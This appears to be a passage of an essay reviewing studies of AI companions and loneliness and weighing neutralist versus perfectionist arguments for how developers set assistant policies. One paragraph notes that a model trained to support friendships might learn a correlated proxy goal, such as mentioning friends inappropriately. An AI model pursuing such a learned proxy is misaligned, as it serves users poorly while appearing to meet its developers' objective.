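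Brief conversations with a chatbot seem to reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a warm, empathetic chatbot, and the effect was about as large as that of talking with another person. The relief returned when people had such a conversation every day for a week. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness only slightly, and a deliberately useless one had no effect. A review of this research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that the companion reduced loneliness more than writing a journal or watching YouTube did.

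UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer experiment with 296 first-semester university students, in which the chatbot no longer had an advantage over a journal. For two weeks, the students exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The comparison may be a little unfair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

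The largest experiment had the worst results for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Yet they enjoyed the conversations, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, so a developer that looked only at ratings would have considered the month a success.

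An experiment this large can detect effects too small for any one person to notice, so its results don't imply that a daily chat makes people miserable. It's also unclear why the chats had this effect. Fréget told Fortune that they might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people a little less inclined to call somebody or go out, but this is a guess.

Much may depend on the product. The French participants used whichever AI tool they liked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a six-week study of college students in which a companion intended to support wellness improved well-being compared with not having the app. Fortune reports that loneliness declined in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot. The decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, since people who join when they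 feel especially lonely will often feel better later anyway.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested whether a chatbot's style affects its users. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the four-week trial with 981 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice, and asked them to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the revised version of the paper, they report that none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

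### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the estimated effect on loneliness was −0.16 (p = 0.02).

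These effects are small and the evidence for them is moderate. If giving up AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the first one would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. The participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from technology to do them good.

The result is surprising because these people weren't using AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Without an assistant, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. This is more relevant to the student than to the companion user. A student who can't get an essay from an assistant may have to ask a classmate about the reading, and the two may then spend time together.

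Together with the French experiment, this supports the worry that AI displaces human company. When people added personal conversations with an AI, they ate alone more often, and when people gave up AI, they saw more of one another. Both are average effects measured over a few weeks, and none of these experiments assigned anyone to spend three hours an evening with an AI. Most of the French participants also made a chatbot part of their daily lives only when researchers asked them to, whereas the companion user chose to.

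The measured effect of a companion also depends on what researchers compare it with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of talking to the companion app Replika with playing word games. In the UBC study, the comparison groups kept a journal or talked with another student, and in the French study, the control group went on with their ordinary lives. The comparison with word games is most informative about users who would otherwise be doing crosswords, and least informative about those who would otherwise be out with friends.

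### Heavy users

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be worse off. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on measures of well-being, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, in which case the same correlation would appear even if the conversations did them no harm.

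Following people over time helps a little. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this may in turn make them lonelier. Knowing which came first rules out some explanations, but something else could still cause both. A divorce, for example, could lead someone to a chatbot in March and leave them lonelier by September because friends have stopped calling, even if the chatbot had no effect.

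*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and a decline in contact with other people seemed to explain the link. This fits the experiments on displacement. But 63% of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it is reliable only if its assumptions about why people drop out are right.

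So a developer that finds the companion user among its heaviest users can infer that heavy users are, on average, somewhat lonelier than others, but not that heavy use made any of them lonely. It can infer even less about someone who says they are content.

### What a questionnaire assumes

Researchers can ask about more than loneliness. The Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele helps to direct, surveys more than 200,000 people in over 20 countries and returns to them every year. Its main index averages people's 0-to-10 answers to 12 questions, two for each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial security. Laukkonen and colleagues note that the study has found some patterns nearly everywhere, such as the importance of social connectedness, and trade-offs that vary from place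 to place.

The choice of these areas reflects a view about what makes a life good. One of the questions on character asks whether people can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. A musician who happily lives from one concert to the next would score lower on that question, though many people admire such a life. Averaging also gives each area a fixed weight. A devoted nurse with money worries may get the same score as a comfortable person with no sense of purpose, but no survey result could show that their lives are equally good.

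The two questions about relationships have a different bias. They cover whether people are content with their relationships and find them as satisfying as they would want, but not whether those relationships involve other people. The companion user could therefore truthfully give the highest answer to both. On this point the questionnaire is closer to a desire theory than to perfectionism. Nozick's deceived man would also have scored well, at least before he learned the truth about his wife.

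Even counts of behaviour can involve a judgment. Fréget and colleagues describe the effects they found as consistently adverse, including an increase in dinners eaten alone. Eating alone is adverse if company is good for people or if they would have preferred it, but it may be an improvement for someone who likes to read at the table. The researchers also asked how lonely people felt, which makes their conclusion much more secure than a count of dinners would.

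Replacing the questions with brain scans wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because someone would still have to decide which patterns of brain activity belong to a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues mention neuroscientists who want to define flourishing by such patterns.

Training an assistant to raise users' life satisfaction would not be neutral, even though users judge their own satisfaction, because some people care about other things more. A novelist may accept years of frustration to write a book, and a nun may think that satisfaction with this life doesn't matter. An assistant that steered them towards whatever raised their scores would be acting on a view of the good that they reject. Training on the Flourishing AI Benchmark would raise the same problem, although its seven dimensions are at least public. The developer could stay neutral by showing users the evidence and letting them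 decide how much their satisfaction matters.

### A choice that nobody regrets

A neutralist can help a user who regrets a choice, because the user has rejected it by their own standards. The neutralist does have to assume that the user judges the choice better afterwards than when making it, which isn't always true. But this assumption is about which of the user's judgments counts, and people with very different conceptions of the good can accept it.

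Sharma and colleagues built their study on this kind of standard. They define disempowerment by whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions fit their own values, which they hold people must discover for themselves. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars when one has GPS, doesn't count unless it affects these things. The study also rates emotional attachment, and its mild level describes pleasant routines and a comfortable attachment in someone whose self-worth doesn't depend on the AI. This description fits the companion user, so the researchers could have examined all of this user's conversations without finding anything to object to.

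Suppose the companion user also passes every other test. They turn down the optional time limit, and six months later they don't regret their evenings. They try two weeks without the companion, see more of their friends and enjoy it, then go back to the companion because they prefer it. Their answers to the loneliness and life-satisfaction questions stay good throughout. A neutralist then has no reason to discourage the habit. A perfectionist can still say that an evening with friends would be better for this user, but needs the further premise that human company is worth more than a chatbot's even to someone who has tried both, prefers the chatbot and feels well.

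The experiments can't establish this premise. Fréget and colleagues found that people became lonelier on average, which would be a reason to expect the same of this user if we knew nothing else about them. But we know that this user isn't lonely.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who knows both prefers. A developer could apply this test by surveying people who have had both close friends and AI companions, and most would probably choose the friends. But the companion user also knows both and chooses the companion. Mill thought that people who prefer the lower pleasure have often lost their capacity for the higher one. To say this of the companion user, a developer would need some sign of the loss other than the preference itself, and someone who enjoys two weeks with their friends shows no such sign.

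A perfectionist can still use data to find out what a way of life lacks. For example, the Turkish students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam than those who practised without AI. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, that result shows a loss even for students who never missed what they hadn't learned. The exam measured the knowledge, but a perfectionist needs Sher's argument, or one like it, to explain why having it makes a life better.

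Moderate perfectionists depend on data more than others because their judgments are partly predictions about most people. Mang defended the value of human relationships by observing that friends relieve loneliness and help with difficult projects. Students at UBC got more relief from a stranger than from a chatbot, and the people who gave up AI turned to one another for help. These results support the claim that a chatbot can't replace close human relationships for most people. If later experiments found that companions relieved loneliness just as well over several years, a moderate perfectionist would have to rely more on the value of mutual care, which is much more controversial.

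The support still extends only to most people. Mang added "if not all" because he expected exceptions. A user who tried two weeks with more company and less chatbot use, and then chose the chatbot again, is quite likely to be one.

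## Do AI developers know enough about the good to act on it?

A developer will never be certain whether the companion user is an exception, so it has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. Sher sets a fairly low bar. In a rule quoted in the symposium with Schefczyk, he says people should not support a policy because of any conception of the good unless that conception meets their "usual standards of justification". This holds ethical claims to the same standard as other claims, so someone who believes a claim about diet after reading two good studies may believe a claim about friendship on similar evidence.

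Kalle Grill, another philosopher in the symposium, points out that the rule refers only to the decision-maker's own standards, so an official who reasons badly without noticing has still followed it. Grill finds this odd, because Sher thinks that reasons and values don't depend on what anybody believes about them. The problem is worse in a company whose usual standard for product decisions requires little deliberation. Sher could reply that people can only apply their own standards. That is true, but other people can apply theirs to the same decision, and his rule doesn't require anyone to let them.

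Mang's 2013 standard for qualified judgments is "beyond reasonable doubt", which a footnote explains as meaning only that there are sufficient reasons to believe the judgments. This makes the standard closer to Sher's rule than its criminal-trial wording suggests. Mang later required that a judgment be widely accepted as well as sound, and outsiders can check whether it is widely accepted. Tahzib objected that finding out whether all reasonable people accept a given judgment would be a daunting task. A company with users in most countries could at least start by surveying them, though a survey would show only what people believe.

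### Doubts about the good and doubts about justice

Some neutralists think no institution could meet even Sher's standard, because nobody can know what is good. In *Knowing about the good*, a chapter of *Beyond Neutrality*, Sher observes that most neutralists don't argue this way. Rawls denied that his theory was sceptical about truth. Dworkin thought people should be free to choose their own ideals because it matters enormously which life they choose, a view that is inconsistent with scepticism.

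The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued that we have reason to doubt every conception of the good, and so shouldn't use any of them to justify what the state does, as McDevitt (2016) explains in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism*. McDevitt also opposes perfectionism but rejects this argument, because the same doubts seem to apply to judgments about justice. Sher likewise sees no more reason to be sceptical about the good than about the matters on which neutralists allow governments to act. Governments collect taxes, for example, even though people have argued about fair taxation for as long as they have argued about the good life.

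A developer that stops its assistant from helping a landlord turn away Muslim tenants is acting on a view about justice. If the developer is confident enough to do that, it can't use uncertainty about values as a reason to avoid every question about friendship or learning.

This parity argument compares whole subjects, but a developer acts on particular judgments. We can be surer that slavery is unjust than that a chatbot can't be a friend, and surer that heroin addiction is bad for people than that inheritance tax should be 40%. Sher's argument removes a general excuse for inaction, but it doesn't support any particular judgment about the good.

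Quong answers the parity argument as he answered Marshall, by saying that disagreements about justice and disagreements about the good differ in kind. In *Disagreement, asymmetry, and liberal legitimacy*, Quong (2005) calls a disagreement justificatory if the people involved share a standard to argue from, and foundational if they don't. He doesn't claim that justice is easier to know about than the good. According to *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014), he accepts that reasonable people hold a range of views on abortion, which he considers a question of justice, and that they hardly disagree about the harms of heavy drinking.

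In one of Quong's examples, Mike opposes recreational drug use because of God's word, while Sara, an atheist, thinks that nothing can be wrong unless it harms other people. Their disagreement is foundational. Sara also disagrees with Tony about whether a government may make the Catholic Church ordain women. She appeals to equal opportunity and he appeals to religious freedom, but each cares about both values. If Tony's side wins a fair vote, Sara can accept the result because it rests on something she believes in. She would have no such reason to accept a win for Mike's side. Quong thinks that disagreements about justice between reasonable people are always like Sara's with Tony, and that disagreements about the good are usually like hers with Mike.

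Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much Tony and Sara have to share. If it is enough that they both believe in freedom, equality and fair cooperation, they may still disagree about whether something else, such as privacy at work, has any value at all. Whoever loses the vote will then lack the reason Sara had for accepting Tony's victory. People who share those three values but disagree about the good could also agree to settle the matter by voting. If Tony and Sara instead have to share every value that either of them mentions, many ordinary disputes about justice would be foundational, and by Quong's reasoning a government couldn't legitimately settle them.

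Other critics attack Quong's starting point. McDevitt thinks Quong relies on an idealised picture of citizens that he can't justify. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* argues that reasonable people can disagree even about reciprocity, the commitment on which political liberals base their account of legitimate power.

These objections leave Quong without a clean division between justice and the good, but his distinction still helps a developer see which disagreements evidence could settle. If two people disagree about whether AI companions keep users from seeing their friends, a good experiment should move at least one of them. No experiment will help if one thinks that only a being with a soul can keep you company and the other thinks that comfort is enough. A developer can hope to become more confident about the effect on friendships, but it should keep the question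 about souls out of its policy, however sure its staff are of the answer.

### Competence in general and in particular

Even if people can know what is good, institutions may be bad at finding it out. Schefczyk describes an "error argument" for neutrality, according to which governments would make so many mistakes about the good that people would do better if governments stayed neutral.

The global error argument is that no institution is competent to judge how well lives go. This would also disqualify them from much of what they do for the sake of justice. A court that awards damages for a lost hand has to judge how much worse life is without one. A social worker who decides whether a child is neglected has to know what children need besides food. A neutralist might answer that these decisions involve only things that everybody wants, but the court still has to weigh the hand against a sum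 of money, and people would weigh them very differently.

The local form of the argument is only that a particular institution is a poor judge of a particular good, and perfectionists can accept that. Mang thought that Finland could probably practise moderate perfectionism well, but that Russia's government could not because it is authoritarian and corrupt. Developers probably differ in similar ways, and each will know more about some goods than others. A developer that has run an AI maths tutor for years may know a lot about how people learn algebra but almost nothing about whether a woman should give up her job to look after her father.

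Developers' distance from users makes this problem worse. McDevitt concludes that a plausible perfectionism has to be particular to a culture and a period. Rawls gave a related explanation of why careful people disagree, which he called the burdens of judgment. These include conflicting evidence, vague concepts and, as Mang reports, the way people's whole life experience shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values. An engineer in San Francisco and a widow in rural Poland could read the same study of AI companions with equal care and still disagree about what it implies for her. The engineer won't remove that disagreement by reading the study more carefully, but might reduce it by asking some widows.

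### How sure is sure enough?

People need more evidence before agreeing to surgery than before trying a new restaurant, because a mistake about surgery costs more. The same reasoning gives a developer a rough threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a judgment fits a given user. If it fits, acting on it makes the user better off by *b*. If it doesn't, acting makes them worse off by *c*. Doing nothing changes nothing. The expected benefit of acting is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only if

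*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose a developer is considering limiting its AI companion to an hour each evening. If the user would do better elsewhere, the gain is 1. If not, the user loses the comfort of their evenings and part of a relationship they have built over years, which they might count as a loss of 4. The developer should then impose the limit only if it is more than 80% sure that the user would do better elsewhere, since 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

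Now suppose the user can switch the limit off in a few seconds. If the judgment is wrong for them, they lose a little time and are perhaps annoyed, so *c* might fall to 0.5. The threshold becomes 0.5/1.5, or one third. A developer that was 60% sure could introduce the limit with the easy opt-out but not without it.

This also shows why criminal courts set such a high standard of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good, a jury should be about 91% sure before it convicts. Perfectionists can likewise use different standards for different measures, requiring something like "beyond reasonable doubt" for those that people can't opt out of and much less confidence for a suggestion they can ignore.

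However, an opt-out can reduce the gains as well as the losses. If half of the people who would have benefited from the limit also switch it off, the average gain falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises from one third to one half. A nearly harmless suggestion may also need good evidence if hardly anyone follows it. Suppose that asking about a friend gives the full gain of 1 to only one in fifty of the users it fits, an average gain of 0.02, and irritates the users it doesn't fit, a loss of 0.05 each. The developer would then have to be about 71% sure.

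The probability also has to account for how the model behaves. Laukkonen and colleagues note that even if developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that was correlated with it during training. A model trained to support friendships might learn to mention friends in every conversation, even when doing so is inappropriate. If a judgment is 90% likely to fit and the model independently has an 85% chance of applying it properly, the chance that both go right is about 77%. That would be too low to justify the evening limit with no opt-out if applying a judgment badly does as much harm as a mistaken judgment.

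This calculation weighs the benefits of perfectionist policies against the risk, whereas Clarke's wager for neutrality assumes that those benefits are worth giving up. But the developer still has to choose values for *b* and *c*, which takes further judgments about the good. A perfectionist who thinks little of chatbots will put the loss of an evening's conversation at 0.4, while the companion user will put it at 4. It is safer to use estimates of the loss from the people who would bear it. The calculation also doesn't account for Schefczyk's argument from respect, so a measure can pass the test and still be wrong.

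### One policy for a billion people

Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users. A judgment about how to live that is sound for 99% of them is about as secure as such a judgment can be, but it would still be unsound for 12 million people. Mang expected qualified judgments to have few exceptions, and 12 million would be few only as a proportion of users.

On these figures, the 12 million exceptions would lose a total of 48 million units under the compulsory evening limit, while everybody else would gain 1,188 million. The limit would therefore produce a large net gain, but many people would think it unfair to make 12 million users much worse off so that others could each gain a little, particularly if most of the 12 million were housebound or worked nights. The easy opt-out would reduce their total loss to 6 million units. Helping these users, whom the policy fits worst, is probably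 a better reason for opt-outs than the effect on the average.

The other danger of scale is that the judgment is wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose 1,200 advisers, each with a million clients, independently decide whether people should spend less time with chatbots. If each has an 80% chance of being right, about 240 will be wrong, and almost certainly between 200 and 280. If instead one developer with the same 80% chance sets a single policy for all 1.2 billion users, there is a one-in-five chance that they all get bad advice. On average, 240 million people get bad advice in both cases, so the threshold formula gives the same result for each. But the single developer's errors are perfectly correlated, which makes them worse in at least three ways.

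Correlated errors are harder to notice because people who have all had the same advice can't compare its results with those of different advice. If a client of a mistaken adviser has a sister whose adviser said the opposite, and she is thriving, the family will start to wonder whether the first adviser was wrong.

The harm to each person can also grow with the number of people affected. If a million people give up board games because an assistant keeps suggesting the gym, the board game clubs will survive, and anyone who regrets the change can go back. But if nearly everyone gives up board games, the clubs will close, and people who regret the change will have no club to go back to.

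Finally, applying one policy to many users can distort the evidence for that policy. Schefczyk suggests in a note that the more people hold a belief about value, the more likely it is that there are good reasons for it. That is sensible if they formed the belief more or less independently. But suppose one assistant has spent three years telling a billion people that solitude is unhealthy. Their agreement is then mostly evidence of what the assistant told them. The developer would have produced the wide acceptance that Mang requires, and could easily mistake it for confirmation. The developer should therefore give more weight to what people thought before the policy began, and to the views of people who don't use the product.

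Competing assistants reduce these dangers only if their developers reach different conclusions.

### What developers can and can't see

The most obvious handicap is a developer's financial interest in the answer. A company has a motive to think well of whatever keeps users talking. It may also have a motive to think badly of it, if it fears bad publicity or if long conversations cost more to run than the subscription brings in. Neither motive shows that a belief is false, but a developer should be most suspicious of its reasoning when the conclusion saves or earns it money, and outsiders can reasonably trust a judgment more when it costs the company money.

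Staff are another source of bias. People who have chosen demanding careers in AI probably admire ambition and disapprove of idleness more than many of their users do. They may find it obvious that the student should write the essays, but struggle to see what is so good about the band. They may also know few people who are housebound, devout or seventy-five. Hiring more widely would help, although anyone who enjoys working at such a company is likely to share some of its outlook.

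Developers also see little of their users' lives. The companion user might never mention the job that is going well or the friend they meet every Saturday, because people tend to bring up what is bothering them. A record of the student's requests would show forty essays but nothing about their music. A teacher who saw the student in class, or a neighbour who heard the band, would know things the chat data doesn't contain. An assistant that asked about everything it couldn't see would know more, but users would have much less privacy.

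Developers have some advantages over governments. They can compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups, whereas a legislature usually has to pass a law for everyone, which makes its effects harder to determine. Developers can also ask thousands of people whether a suggestion helped and withdraw it the same day, while a parliament may take years to repeal a mistaken law.

These advantages mostly concern effects, and an experiment can't show which effects make a life better. A developer can restore an old setting in minutes, but that won't bring back a friendship that ended in the meantime or teach a graduate what they would have learned from writing three years of essays. When a developer works out *c*, it should include the damage that reversal wouldn't undo.

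This suggests that developers know enough to act on a few broad judgments in mild ways. A developer can be well over one-third confident that most people benefit from close relationships, and the loss from asking one polite question is small. But the developer has no comparable grounds for being 80% sure that a contented adult would be better off without the second and third hours of conversation.

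### Acting on judgments that may be wrong

Fallibilists hold that any of our beliefs might be false, and that we can still act on them if we stay ready to correct them. Companies find it easier to profess this view than to organize their work around it. The friends clause in the moderate draft, which lets the assistant ask once more about a friend the user has mentioned, illustrates what organizing work this way might involve.

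The developer would first publish its reasons. It would say that it thinks close relationships are good for most people, if not all, roughly how sure it is that the question will help, and how much it expects the question to burden people who don't want it. It would also describe the best objections it had heard. This answers Grill's worry about Sher's rule, since readers could apply their own standards to the reasoning. A hermit, for example, might object that the developer had underestimated how tiresome the question is.

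Then it would run a trial. It could recruit volunteers, choose half of them at random to get the question for three months, and announce beforehand what result would make it drop the clause, such as fewer than half of the people who got the question being glad of it. The trial would have to be large, because the average result could be good even if the question is painful for a small group. If 1% of people are exceptions, 1,000 volunteers will include about ten of them, too few to learn much from, while 100,000 will include about a thousand. After the trial, the developer could keep leaving the question out for some volunteers as a comparison group.

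People outside the company should review the results. Mang similarly recommends that governments supporting the arts could leave decisions to independent organisations or to bodies whose members they don't choose. He also advises decision-makers not to trust their own rankings too much before discussing them, because the better one understands Chinese and Western painting, the harder it is to say which is more valuable. A developer's reviewers should come from several countries and include people who live happily in ways the policy discourages. They should be able to see the data and publish their disagreements. If the company pays them and can dismiss them, users will have good reason to doubt their independence.

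The draft gives each clause an expiry date, but renewal can become a formality. Before renewing a clause, the developer should have to compare the predictions it published with what happened. If it was 80% sure of each of ten judgments and only four held up, it should be much less sure of the eleventh.

This process would work badly for a compulsory evening limit, because a trial would take away the conversations whose value is in dispute, and the people who would miss them most are unlikely to volunteer. It works much better for a question that anyone can turn off. If the companion user turns it off, the developer should treat that as only weak evidence against the clause, since it expected some exceptions.
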